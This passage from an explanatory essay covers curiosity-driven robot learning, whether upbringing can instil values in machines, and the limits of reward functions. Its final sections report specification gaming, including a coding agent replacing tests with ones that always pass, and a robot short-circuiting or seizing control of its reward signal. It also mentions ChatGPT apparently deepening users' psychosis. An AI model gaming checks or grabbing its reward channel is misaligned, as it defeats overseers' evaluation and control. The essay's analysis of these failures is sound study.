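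The evidence that curiosity leads a robot from easy skills to hard ones, as it did for the AIBO, also looks weaker than it first did. In the preprint, Tinker and colleagues reported that watching an object came first, then approaching it, then touching and pushing it. In the published results, only pushing to the left and right clearly developed more slowly than the other four actions, which developed at about the same speed.

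One result resembles child development quite closely. The researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, and nine of ten robots got these right, then wrong, then right again. Children follow the same pattern when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. But every robot in this test was curious, so we can't tell from it whether curiosity was responsible.

Tinker and colleagues point out that infants begin to learn language after months of moving about and interacting with people, whereas their robots started from nothing and needed about 60,000 trials. They suggest giving future robots basic movements in advance, teaching simple tasks before complex ones, and letting a robot ask its tutor for help. Oudeyer, Baranes and Kaplan recommended similar constraints.

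### Exploring a game without instructions

A better test of curiosity would leave out the tutor. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares children, adults and AI agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. The player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, finds food and water and fights off attackers. Some achievements depend on others. For example, a player needs a wooden pickaxe before mining stone. When the player dies, the game starts again in a new world.

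In the 2025 preprint, Lidayan and colleagues analysed data from 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12. Participants watched a short video about the controller and then played for up to 20 minutes. Nobody told them what to aim for, and the screen showed no score.

The AI agents played for a million steps each. One type, NovelD, earned an intrinsic reward for crossing from familiar situations into new ones. Another, APT, earned one for reaching as wide a variety of situations as possible. A third type earned an extrinsic reward that the researchers wrote for the game. It gave 1 for each achievement the first time it occurred in a game, added 0.1 when the agent gained health, and subtracted 0.1 when the agent lost health. A fourth type acted at random.

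Adults explored better than both types of intrinsically motivated agent on all five of the study's scores. The agents with the extrinsic reward also beat the intrinsically motivated agents on most scores, and about matched the adults on the average share of achievements reached per game. Agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions as people to perform similarly.

This counts against curiosity alone, though less than it might seem to. Most of the scores measured achievements, which is what the extrinsic reward was for. The people also had more than curiosity to guide them. About three quarters of the children and half of the adults had played Minecraft before, so they already knew what a pickaxe was for. Every player's character also got hungry, thirsty and tired, and died if the player neglected these needs.

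### Diversity, information and control

Lidayan and colleagues then asked what successful explorers had in common. They computed three quantities from each player's record. State diversity, or entropy, is high when a player spreads their time over many different situations. Information gain depends on how often the player has tried each action in each situation, and after N attempts the total is

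log(1 + N)

so the first attempt adds about 0.69, but the tenth adds only 0.10. For empowerment, Lidayan and colleagues added up its value in every situation the player had met.

In the preprint, Lidayan and colleagues found that players with more state diversity and empowerment reached more achievements, but information gain had no significant relationship with success. They suggested that information gain might be a poor guide because a player can collect it by trying every button in every situation, even though most of the buttons do nothing. In the version published in November 2026, they report that all three quantities rose with progress in both children and adults, although information gain did so less strongly in children.

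Diversity rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept growing. Lidayan and colleagues take this to mean that an explorer should seek novelty first and control later. This result and the evolved reward schedules that began with novelty are both only weak evidence for that order.

The correlations do not establish that people explore in order to gain diversity or empowerment, because progress in Crafter increases both almost automatically. The researchers defined a situation partly by what the player was carrying, so making a pickaxe puts the player in a new situation. It also lets the player do more things with a rock. A child who cared only about building a house would score well on both measures.

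The AI agents provide further reason for caution. NovelD ended up with about as much diversity and empowerment as the agents with the extrinsic reward, and with more information gain, but it reached fewer achievements, so high values on these measures were evidently not enough. APT was rewarded for diversity but ended up with less of it than the other trained agents, at least as the researchers measured it. It may therefore have done poorly because it failed to maximise its reward, rather than because the idea of rewarding diversity is flawed.

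Some children talked to themselves as they played, and those who more often stated a goal, such as "I need meat!", reached more achievements. The correlation was 0.8, but it came from only ten children, and Lidayan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. If the correlation holds up in a larger sample, it would fit the idea that explorers do better when they put their goals into words. Children learn those words from other people, so this would be a form of social guidance that works even when a child plays alone.

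### What an explorer knows when a task arrives

Curiosity might be worth having even if a curious robot never does anything useful on its own, because what it learns could help when somebody gives it a task. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 intrinsic rewards, which they sorted into three families: curiosity (mainly prediction error and uncertainty), entropy (visiting rare situations) and competency (empowerment and distinguishable skills).

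Every agent used the same basic program, DreamerV3, which learns a model of its world and practises inside that model. An agent first explored, guided only by its intrinsic reward. A second policy then learned a task by practising inside the agent's model, where a predictor of the task reward scored it. The researchers compared this policy's score with that of an agent trained on the task from the start, which they set at 100%.

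The experiments also compared three ways for the model to represent what the agent sensed. One version reconstructed the whole observation, another predicted a compact summary of the next observation, and the third matched its internal state to a summary of the current one. Curiosity with reconstruction gave the best results overall, but the best combination varied between experiments.

The results depended greatly on the environment. In 25 tasks of controlling simulated bodies, many of the intrinsic rewards reached 100% after a million steps of exploration. In Craftax, a reimplementation of Crafter that the agents saw as images, the best of them reached 51% after five million steps. Many of the entropy and competency rewards were no more useful there than exploring at random.

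For simulated bodies, this is the strongest evidence that curiosity can be enough. An agent with no teacher and no bodily needs learned enough to do as well as one that had practised the task all along. We would also expect this result if the body guides what the agent learns. A simulated leg can move in only a limited number of ways, and most of what an agent can learn about moving it will help with walking. In Craftax, by contrast, an agent can keep learning facts about grass and water without getting any closer to a pickaxe.

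The comparison does not isolate this explanation, however, because the bodies provided joint positions while Craftax provided images, and the kinds of action available also differed. Keller and colleagues suspect that competency rewards did badly in Craftax because control is hard to estimate from images.

In the Crafter results, empowerment rose as human players progressed, but rewards of that general kind did little for agents in almost the same game. So a quantity that good explorers end up with can still be a poor reward for a beginner.

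A method called Never Give Up did best in the image-based tasks that required combining several steps. It rewards novelty by multiplying a measure of what is new in the current attempt by a measure of what is new across all the agent's attempts. With only the second measure, the agent would permanently stop being rewarded for visiting a familiar place, even though it may have to pass through that place to reach something new.

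### Practice that a robot gives itself

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, also had robots play first and receive their tasks later. Their system, RATs, controls a robot arm with programs that a language model writes. During play, the model looks at the scene and suggests things to try. The system gives each suggestion a score:

score = novelty × 4r(1 − r)

Here r is a cautious estimate of how often the required skills succeed. Novelty is the average of 1 ÷ √(N + 1) over all skill-object pairs in the task, where N is the number of times the robot has tried that skill on that object.

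Suppose the robot has tried to lift a rattle three times, and lifting works half the time. The novelty is 0.5 and the second factor is 1, so the score is 0.5. If the robot has never pushed the rattle but pushing works nine times out of ten, the novelty is 1 and the second factor is 0.36, so the score is 0.36. The robot practises lifting because it has the higher score. A skill that always fails or always succeeds has a score of 0, however new the object is.

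Other parts of the system check each step of an attempt, diagnose failures and decide whether to try again. When an attempt succeeds, the system saves the useful parts of the program as skills in a library, and it later hides any that keep failing. After the play period, Zhang and colleagues froze the library and gave the robot tasks it had not chosen.

RATs succeeded on 43.8% of attempts in one set of simulated tasks, compared with 23.2% for CaP-Agent0, an existing system that had not played. In another set, RATs succeeded on 38.0% and CaP-Agent0 on 21.0%. These differences overstate the effect of play, because RATs also used its team of planners and checkers during the test, while CaP-Agent0 used a single agent.

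A cleaner comparison added only the library to CaP-Agent0. Its success rate rose by 8.9 percentage points in a simulator where the robot had never played, and by 8.8 points in preliminary tests on physical robots. Zhang and colleagues also report that skills from this kind of play helped more than skills from random play. So what a robot practises matters, and a robot can choose useful practice with a formula that has no term for the later tasks.

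It is hard to call this curiosity alone, though, because the language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. When the robot comes across a drawer, the model is likely to suggest opening it. A robot with the same formula but no language model might suggest tapping the drawer in 40 different places. The formula selects the task, but the list of candidates already reflects what people do with drawers and cups.

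### Curious networks with brain-like limits

Poli and colleagues make the boldest claim for curiosity, in a paper whose abstract appears in MindBlog's *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (2026). They tested how 275 infants between 8 and 15 months old explore out of curiosity, then built their findings into artificial neural networks. The networks chose among 20 cognitive tasks as they trained, and had to work under physical limits similar to the brain's.

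According to DoNews's *研究发现好奇心驱动类脑结构演化* (2026), a machine-generated news brief, the Cambridge team used recordings of the infants' eye movements and trained thousands of networks. A network switched tasks when its rate of learning crossed a threshold. The more curious networks generalised better and formed separate modules, and their connections grew and thinned out roughly as a human brain's do. Their structure came to resemble a brain aged about 20, while the less curious networks stopped at the equivalent of about nine.

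Poli and colleagues conclude that curiosity and brain-like limits are together sufficient for complex structures and abilities to develop. The contrast between more and less curious networks is evidence that curiosity contributes something, but it does not show how a curious network would develop without the limits. The researchers also supplied the 20 tasks, so curiosity could determine how long a network practised each one, but not whether any were worth practising.

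The match with human brains also does not prove that infants learn this way. MindBlog notes that a network can reproduce some summary properties of a brain without developing by the same process. An equivalent age of 20 describes how the network's connections are arranged and does not mean that it can do what a 20-year-old can.

### Which results separate the two sides

Oudeyer and his colleagues never doubted that curiosity helps, so faster learning with curiosity is consistent with both views. The results from the command-following robots, the robot arm that gained from play and the brain-like networks therefore don't favor either view. In all three cases, people had narrowed down what there was to learn.

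The experiments with simulated bodies and the two versions of Crafter help more in deciding between the two sides. The first refute the strong claim that a learner always needs a teacher or a bodily need to direct its exploration. The Crafter results count against the opposite claim, that curiosity will lead to useful skills in any environment. A defender of curiosity can fairly reply that these results show only the limits of current reward formulas and learning algorithms, especially since APT did not achieve much of what it was rewarded for. But this reply relies on the hope that future systems will do better.

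None of the five studies varied the two kinds of help in dispute, early limits on the body and guidance from a caregiver. To do that, researchers could give several groups of robots the same curiosity reward and the same amount of practice. Some robots would start with most of their joints locked, and others with all of them free. Some would have a caregiver who chose their toys, and others would find the same toys scattered around the room. If the robots with neither kind of help eventually did as well as the rest on unfamiliar tasks, curiosity would be enough, at least for those tasks. If they fell further behind as their bodies and rooms became more complicated, Oudeyer, Baranes and Kaplan would be right that curiosity alone is not enough.

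Even a clear win for curiosity would not show that it is enough on its own. In Keller and colleagues' experiments, the explorers had learned enough to make walking possible, but the second policy learned to walk only after someone supplied a reward for it.

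## Whether upbringing can give a machine its goals

Parents do not write reward functions for their children, yet children pick up many of their parents' values. If a robot infant did the same, its designers could have a kind family raise it instead of defining kindness in a formula. The robot would learn kindness through its upbringing, much as Turing hoped his child machine would learn through education.

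Everyone in this dispute agrees that upbringing shapes children, but they disagree about where its influence comes from. If children get their values mostly from their surroundings, any capable learner might absorb them too. But if acquiring values depends on inherited mechanisms for responding to parents, a robot without those mechanisms could be raised in a very kind home and still not learn values from it.

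### The lever and the machinery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued for the second view in his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The name comes from a television episode he had heard about, in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. Their captain pries off the lever that controls this ability and takes it to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it was connected to. Yudkowsky thinks people who propose to raise an AI in a loving family are making the same mistake.

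The argument has four steps:

1. A parent's love changes a child by acting on machinery in the child's brain.
2. A response that depends on the environment needs more machinery than the same response without the condition.
3. Natural selection built this machinery into people, but an AI has only what its design gives it.
4. The same love will therefore not have the same effect on an AI unless its designers build the machinery too.

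People tend to overlook the inborn machinery because it is always there, whereas upbringing visibly differs from one family to the next. So when a kind adult comes from a kind home, they credit only the home.

Yudkowsky illustrates the second step with fur. An animal that always has a thick coat needs only the means to grow one. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather also needs a way to sense the cold and a mechanism that makes fur grow in response. Someone who puts this second animal in a cold room and sees fur appear may conclude that the cold caused it, although the animal needed more complicated genes than one with a permanent coat.

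In support of the third step, he points out that children do not simply copy what is around them. Children who hear a mixture of broken languages grow up speaking a creole, a new language with a full grammar that no adult taught them. Soviet posters and schooling failed to produce selfless workers. Children also misbehave to find out where the limits are, whereas a robot could ask, and they return kindness for kindness, as natural selection might have favoured in small groups. No programmer would want to write all of these tendencies into a machine.

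A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would still try to make them after a loving upbringing. Yudkowsky adds that it would be easier to program a machine to be kind unconditionally than to program one that becomes kind only if its parents are, so a designer who can't do the first can't do the second either.

The argument works in the simple case of the robot on the play mat. If the robot's reward depends only on energy and warmth, it can see the caregiver's smile, but the smile doesn't affect its reward. Her attention affects the reward only once the designers add a drive for attention.

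The claim that unconditional kindness is easier to program is less convincing. It holds for fur, because growing a coat only in the cold takes the same instructions as always growing one, plus a trigger. But a program that can learn any language from examples is probably easier to write than one that contains the whole of French. If kindness involves thousands of details that vary between people and places, it may be more like French than fur. Yudkowsky accepts that some information has to come from the environment, but argues that the hard part is getting the machine to respond to it in the right way. The comparison with French does not refute this. It only suggests that the machinery for responding could be fairly small and general.

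In 2008 Yudkowsky pictured programmers writing an AI's reactions line by line. Companies now train neural networks, which develop many behaviours that nobody wrote. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of its online supplement, *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, presents a version of the argument that doesn't depend on hand-written code. It says that an AI differs so much from a human brain in structure and origin that it would not respond to a kindergarten as a child does. On this account even cruelty is a human trait, because the human brain is predisposed towards both cruelty and kindness, though some children learn one and some the other.

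The supplement's evidence that training gives AI other values is that ChatGPT has seemed to lead mentally unwell people further into psychosis. This is a good example of behavior that nobody should want, but it is a weak test of upbringing because ChatGPT was never brought up in the way a child is.

### The case for nurture

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, points out in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* that people have always had to produce intelligent, independent beings who share their goals. They do it by raising children, and she thinks AI researchers should study the people who are good at it.

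Gopnik sees two difficulties with building a machine that simply helps people get what they want. The first is that people often don't know what they want, or want things that conflict. For example, she preferred writing her column to scrolling through bad news, but had to turn off the internet to finish it. The second is that the world changes, so an intelligent machine would need to be able to revise its goals. Caregivers already deal with this by passing on the values of earlier generations while giving children a protected place to try out new ones. Some children reject what their parents wanted for them, and Gopnik thinks this freedom is part of what makes human upbringing work.

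This makes Gopnik's aim different from that of an engineer who wants a robot to adopt a fixed set of values. She also distinguishes care from a bargain. A father looking after a helpless baby has extended his own interests to include the baby's, rather than trading favours with it. She thinks that if truly independent machines ever exist, people will have to care for them in this way and help them create their own goals.

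Her proposal is compatible with most of Yudkowsky's argument. She thinks upbringing depends on abilities in children as well as caregivers, including an understanding of other people's minds. In the 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, she rejected nature versus nurture as a framework. She also regards today's AI as a cultural technology rather than an intelligence, so her advice is about machines that do not exist yet. It covers what the caregiver should do, but the designer would still have to work out how to build a machine with a child's abilities.

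Some people who work on AI argue that in any sufficiently capable system, the training data and procedure (nurture) matter more than the chips, the type of network and the learning algorithm (nature). They argue that reading about ancient Rome is a better way to predict what a chatbot will write about it than studying the chatbot's network. They also expect capable minds to resemble each other, because few designs work well. For example, separately trained image networks tend to develop similar detectors for curves. Values are made out of concepts, so if capable systems develop similar concepts, perhaps they will develop similar values too.

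The last step doesn't follow. Two people can have the same concept of a paperclip although only one of them wants more paperclips.

The training procedure is also hard to count as nurture, because a video of family life teaches a machine nothing until someone specifies how the machine should learn from it. A robot could wander around a family's house until it found a chessboard, then play against itself for ten years, learning only from who wins. However much the family loved it, it would learn only chess. A defender of nurture would exclude this robot because of the way it learns, which is the sort of built-in machinery that Yudkowsky says people forget about.

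### Machines that copy people

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a harder case for Yudkowsky. In the first stage of training, a model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log₂ p

where p is the probability it gave to the word that the human author actually wrote. If p was 1/8, the loss is 3 bits, and if p was 1/2, it is 1 bit. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over an enormous amount of text.

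When someone writes that their dog has died, the reply is usually sympathetic, so a language model learning to predict text learns to predict sympathetic words, even though it gets no reward for kindness at this stage. Companies then usually train the model further with rewards, so a finished chatbot has learned from more than imitation.

This weakens the third step of the argument, at least as Yudkowsky put it in 2008, when he asked whether programmers were really going to write the code for a sullen teenager. They don't have to, because a model trained on enough teenagers' writing can write like a sullen teenager on request. Its designers supplied a general method of learning to predict text, and the model learned the sullenness from what people had written.

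The supplement's answer, in a footnote, is that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. This comparison works well for bodily states. A robot that learns only by predicting videos of a family will say "I'm hungry" when a family member would, such as just before dinner. Even if its designers connect its battery gauge to the network, the robot could talk about hunger every day without ever asking for its charger. Training will teach the network to ignore the gauge, because the battery level doesn't help predict what the family will do.

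The comparison works less well for kindness, which is mostly a response to another person's condition. The videos show when a person is crying and how the others respond. A robot that copied the family accurately could comfort a crying caregiver without having any sympathy, and for many purposes that would be enough. It would be less dependable in situations that no family had filmed, where it would have to extrapolate.

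Copying also differs from childhood in that children turn fragments of language into a full grammar, whereas a model that learned only from those fragments would be expected to produce more fragments. Something similar may be true of morals. Yudkowsky mentions that abused children are much more likely than others to abuse their own children, but that many grow up to be decent adults. A machine that learned only to predict a cruel household would have no comparable tendency to turn out better than the household did, so in this respect it would depend more on its upbringing than a child does.

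### A robot that discovered conversation

A robot might also become interested in people without copying them or having a social drive. In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) asked why children put so much effort into learning to talk. Children might have an inborn drive to communicate, or they might talk because it gets them food and comfort. Oudeyer and Kaplan explored a third possibility, that children talk because they find learning to talk interesting.

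The researchers used an extended version of the Playground Experiment, with the same kind of robot dog, the same reward for learning progress, and again one toy to bite and one to bash. The robot could now also make sounds. Two extra numbers set the pitch and length of each sound, and two extra sensor readings gave the pitch and length of whatever it heard. A second robot dog, which the researchers called the adult, stood out of reach. To the young robot, it was just another object with a tag on it. The researchers had programmed the adult to imitate the young robot's sounds in a lower voice, but only when the young robot was looking at it.

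An experiment took about half a day. In the run that Oudeyer and Kaplan describe in detail, the robot again started with random movements, went through a period when it would try to bite the adult or bark at a toy, and then progressed to biting and bashing the right toys. It then entered a new stage, in which it mostly made sounds at the adult and listened to the replies.

Most of the other runs went from mismatched actions to well-matched ones and then to vocal interaction, though the paper gives no exact count. Oudeyer and Kaplan think vocal interaction came last because it was harder to learn. A bite either succeeds or fails, but the pitch and length of a reply can take any value within a range.

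This is evidence against a strict reading of the detached lever. The adult's replies changed the young robot's behavior, although no part of the robot was specifically for communication. The researchers acknowledge that they had made this outcome likely, because the robot's sounds had no effect except to make the adult reply. But many parents also make sure that their babies' sounds get a response.

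A robot can be interested in its caregiver without caring what she wants. If it were rewarded for learning progress, it would get just as much reward from learning what hurts her as from learning what pleases her.

The interest may not last, either, since learning progress runs out. The adult robot followed one simple rule, so the young robot would presumably have lost interest in the adult once it had learned the rule. A human parent responds differently as a child improves and could stay interesting for years. But a robot that could predict its caregiver perfectly would have no reason left to go near her. It would still know in detail what she likes and dislikes, which could be very useful to a robot that had some other reason to please her.

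### What foster care changed in Bucharest

The best evidence on how much upbringing matters to children comes from Romania. In 1966 the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu banned abortion and contraception to increase the population, and poor families abandoned thousands of children to state institutions. In such institutions, one adult typically looks after 12 to 15 children. Earlier research had found that children in institutions did worse than children in foster care, but foster families might have chosen the healthier children.

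The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by assigning children at random. Its researchers recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from the city's six institutions for young children and assigned them by drawing slips of paper from a hat. Half went to foster families, whom the researchers had recruited and trained because Bucharest had almost no foster care. The other half received the usual care. Romanian authorities made all later decisions about where the children lived, and the study did not keep any child in an institution.

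Nelson, Fox and Zeanah (2013) describe the early results in *Anguish of the Abandoned Child*. At 42 months, 18% of the children in the usual-care group were securely attached to someone, compared with almost half of those in foster care and 65% of local children who had always lived with their own families. The usual-care group's average IQ was in the low to middle 70s during the preschool years, and foster care raised IQ by about ten points.

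*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combines 7,088 observations from follow-ups between ages 30 months and 18 years. The table shows the average difference between the two groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Foster care compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| IQ | +0.39 |
| Height, weight and head size | +0.28 |
| Not seeking or accepting comfort (reactive attachment disorder) | −0.61 |
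| Approaching strangers indiscriminately (disinhibited social engagement disorder) | −0.35 |
| Internalising problems, such as anxiety | −0.22 |
| Externalising problems, such as aggression | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | −0.05 (not significant) |

The largest effect was on how children behaved towards their caregivers. These figures may understate the benefit of growing up in a family, because all but 13 children in the usual-care group had also moved to families by age 18. However, caregivers gave many of the ratings, and foster parents may describe their children more favourably than institution staff do.

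One follow-up, *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015), came closer to measuring values. It assessed 95 children from the trial, when they were nearly 13, for callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and empathy and little concern for others (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023, *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*). Children who had started life in institutions had more of these traits than children who had not. Foster care reduced the traits, but only in boys. The reduction seemed to depend on how caregivers responded when a child was distressed, not on how warm they were. This last finding is less secure than the rest because the researchers had not assigned responsiveness at random.

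These results make it very hard to argue that a child's nature determines everything. They also fit Minsky's idea of attachment learning, but nobody measured whether the foster children took on their foster parents' goals, and a lack of guilt is not the same as a lack of values. The children in the institutions also had less conversation and less to do, so a lack of love may not explain all of the results.

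We cannot learn from the trial how a machine would respond to a loving family, because every participant had a human brain. The researchers varied the children's upbringing, but both groups had whatever brain mechanisms children use to respond to it. Yudkowsky and his opponents would both have predicted that foster care would help.

### The comparison that would decide it

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to vary the learner as well as the upbringing. Yoshida and Man varied the learner in a simulation that compared agents with and without concern for a partner, but their agents had no caregiver.

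A full experiment could use robots with identical bodies, learning algorithms and rewards for energy and curiosity. Half would also have social rewards, such as one for approval. In each half, some robots would grow up with a caregiver who praised them for being careful and objected when they broke things. The others would have a caregiver who smiled and spoke just as often, but at times unrelated to their behaviour. All the robots would charge automatically, since otherwise they might learn to please the caregiver to get electricity.

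The test would take place after the caregiver had been away long enough for ordinary learned values to fade. Each robot would come across something fragile that it had never seen before, such as a pair of glasses. Its curiosity would give it a reason to break them. Suppose the share of robots that left the glasses alone turned out like this:

| | Responsive caregiver | Unresponsive caregiver |
|---|---|---|
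| With social rewards | 70% | 30% |
| Without social rewards | 30% | 30% |

Yudkowsky would be right, because upbringing would have made a difference of 40 percentage points to the robots with social rewards and none to the robots without them. He would be wrong if the robots without social rewards also reached 70% with a responsive caregiver. If all the robots with social rewards reached 70%, whoever raised them, the result would be due to the rewards alone and not to upbringing.

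A third group of robots should have no social rewards but should first learn to predict how people behave, as language models do. If these robots spared the glasses only after a responsive upbringing, then a general ability to copy people would be enough for upbringing to have this effect, and designers would not need to reproduce a child's social drives.

A failure would be harder to interpret. If upbringing made no difference even to the robots with social rewards, the designers might have built the wrong rewards. A drive for attention can reward a robot for being scolded, and nobody yet knows how to build Byrnes's Approval Reward.

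## Whether a learner comes to want what it is rewarded for

Sutton's reward hypothesis of 2004 seems to support the assumption that a robot infant's goal is whatever its reward function scores. The hypothesis, as quoted in Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Reward in this sense is not the same as pleasure. An athlete who trains through pain can still be pursuing reward, because the reward lies in a later achievement.

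The hypothesis is about which goals a reward signal can describe. Even if it is true, designers can choose the wrong reward, and a robot can learn to pursue something other than the reward it received.

### A goal that no reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined the hypothesis mathematically. They imagined a designer, Alice, who knows which policies she would accept from a learner, Bob, but can communicate with him only through reward. Her reward function has to be Markov, meaning the reward for a step depends only on that step. She succeeds if every policy she accepts earns a higher return than every policy she rejects.

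The designer cannot convey some simple goals through rewards, such as moving across a grid in the same direction throughout, whichever direction that is, when the robot's situation consists only of its position. A smaller example shows why. Suppose a robot infant meets a rattle and then a ball, and its designer wants it to pick up both with the same hand, either left or right. Let a and b be the rewards for picking up the rattle with the left and right hand, and c and d the rewards for picking up the ball with the left and right hand.

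| | Ball with left hand | Ball with right hand |
|---|---|---|
| Rattle with left hand | a + c | a + d |
| Rattle with right hand | b + c | b + d |

The two policies the designer wants earn a + c and b + d, and the two unwanted policies earn a + d and b + c. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the wanted policies can't both earn more than both unwanted ones, whatever numbers the designer picks.

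Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four situations and three actions. Nearly every test included some sets that no Markov reward could express, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also found an efficient algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward function exists and, if so, produces one.

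They also show that there may be no single reward function that expresses a task in all of several environments, even when a designer can express it in each one separately. The designer of a robot that will be used in more than one home therefore needs to know what those homes are.

The two-handed robot's problem is easy to fix. If the robot's situation includes which hand it used last, the designer can give it a reward of 1 for using that hand again. Another option is a multidimensional reward, which uses several reward signals at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, some multidimensional reward can pick out that set.

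### When the reward hypothesis holds

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, where a history is everything the learner observes and does. They show that a Markov reward can express the goal if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms.

The first four come from the standard theory of rational choice:

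1. Completeness: for any two options, the goal ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

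These four guarantee that a number can measure how good each history is. The designer could then reward each step by how much it improves the history so far, but computing that reward might require a perfect memory of everything that has happened. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. It requires that the value of a history, u, break down as

u(first step, then the rest) = r(first step) + γ(first step) × u(the rest)

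where γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that can vary from step to step. The first step can make the difference between two possible continuations count for less, but it can't reverse which one is better. Using the same hand twice breaks this rule, because the left hand is the better choice for the ball after one first step and the worse choice after the other.

Some engineering goals break the other axioms. Suppose a designer wants a robot infant to learn as much as possible while keeping its expected damage at or below 1 unit. Plan A brings 5 units of learning and 1 of damage, and plan B brings 8 units of learning and 2 of damage. Only A is within the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out the plan or stays in its cot, where it learns nothing and suffers no damage. Expected learning and damage are now 2.5 and 0.5 for A, and 4 and 1 for B. Both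 plans are within the limit, so B is better. The coin toss has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that completeness rules out values that can't be compared. Some people think that values such as justice and mercy can't always be ranked against each other, even as equally good. A reward function can't represent this, because any two numbers can be compared. Solms and colleagues had a similar worry about adding a robot's bodily needs together.

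These results narrow the hypothesis but don't refute it. A designer can often repair a failure of the fifth axiom by giving the robot more memory. Failures of completeness are harder to repair, but they matter only if a reasonable goal can leave two options unranked.

### Is maximising reward enough?

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), who had all worked with Abel, later argued for a different limit in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*. They start from the fact that a real robot can't sense everything relevant to its next decision. It has to deal with what it doesn't know, and people often do this by changing their surroundings. They tidy a desk before starting work, and a man with Alzheimer's disease may write an address in a notebook he always carries. Good Tetris players rotate a falling piece on the screen even though they could picture the rotation in their heads.

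Actions like these bring a benefit only later, and a standard learner that lacks the relevant information tends to treat that benefit as noise. It might eventually learn to take notes, but only by luck and a great deal of averaging. Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that a learner needs a second principle besides reward, which they call coherence, a drive to resolve confusion by improving the fit between the learner and its surroundings.

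Harutyunyan and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and conceptual, and leave most of the mathematics for later work. They also accept that organising a workspace may, and should, eventually lead to more reward. Their paper is therefore better understood as claiming that even the correct reward may be too poor a guide for a robot to learn to reach its goal. This is not a counterexample to the reward hypothesis, which only requires that a reward can describe the goal. A defender of reward could answer that designers, or an automated search for reward functions, could add a bonus for taking notes. Harutyunyan and colleagues would probably count that bonus as evidence for their view, since they point out that engineers already add such extra objectives to help learners represent their surroundings.

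### Two gaps between reward and intention

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course. The designers of a learning program wanted it to finish the race, but they rewarded it with those points. It learned to earn more points by abandoning the race and driving in circles, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared.

This is specification gaming. The fault is in the reward function, because the boat learned what its reward encouraged. The same thing can happen with a program that earns reward when its code passes a set of tests, if it can replace the tests with ones that always pass.

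Goal misgeneralisation is a different fault, which can occur even when the reward function is fine. A learner that plans ahead has to judge plans it hasn't carried out yet, so it uses its value function, which can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. For example, a robot whose charger used to be by the window may still head there after someone has moved it.

Byrnes gives a human example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug, even though their brain's reward function would score it very highly. They refuse because they have never taken it and have learned to see addiction as bad. Some people even change their own reward function to match their learned values. For example, a person with an alcohol problem may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

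Most of us would call refusing the drug wise, but the refusal would look like a failure to someone who wrote the reward function expecting it to determine behaviour. A learner that edits its own reward would also be hard to predict.

The refusal also depends on never trying the drug. Suppose a robot could get a reward of 100 by short-circuiting its own reward wire, and that shaking a rattle has a value of 1. The robot has never touched the wire, so its estimate for doing so is 0 and it prefers the rattle. If it touches the wire once by accident, with a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate becomes

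0 + 0.5 × (100 − 0) = 50

and the robot will want to do it again.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the aim

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed the common argument that a machine that learned by maximising reward must want reward. When a robot shakes a rattle and receives a reward, the learning algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the shake, even if the robot has no concept of reward. The goals it ends up with depend on which computations were active when rewards arrived, and those computations might be about rattles rather than reward.

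On this view, reward shapes a learner the way breeding shapes a dog. A designer should ask what each reward will strengthen and not assume that the finished robot will try to maximize its reward.

Byrnes agrees with much of this. He expects a learner to want noticeable things in the world that have tended to come just before reward. In his example, a machine that is rewarded when somebody presses a big red button on the wall will probably want the button pressed, and may try to take control of it. But it won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button, even if it understands the wiring. A commenter on his essay thought this outcome was fragile, because a slightly less capable machine might be satisfied with a video of the button and a slightly more capable one might go for the wire. Byrnes answered that the video would soon lose its appeal because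 no reward would follow it, and that understanding how an addictive drug works does not make a person want it.

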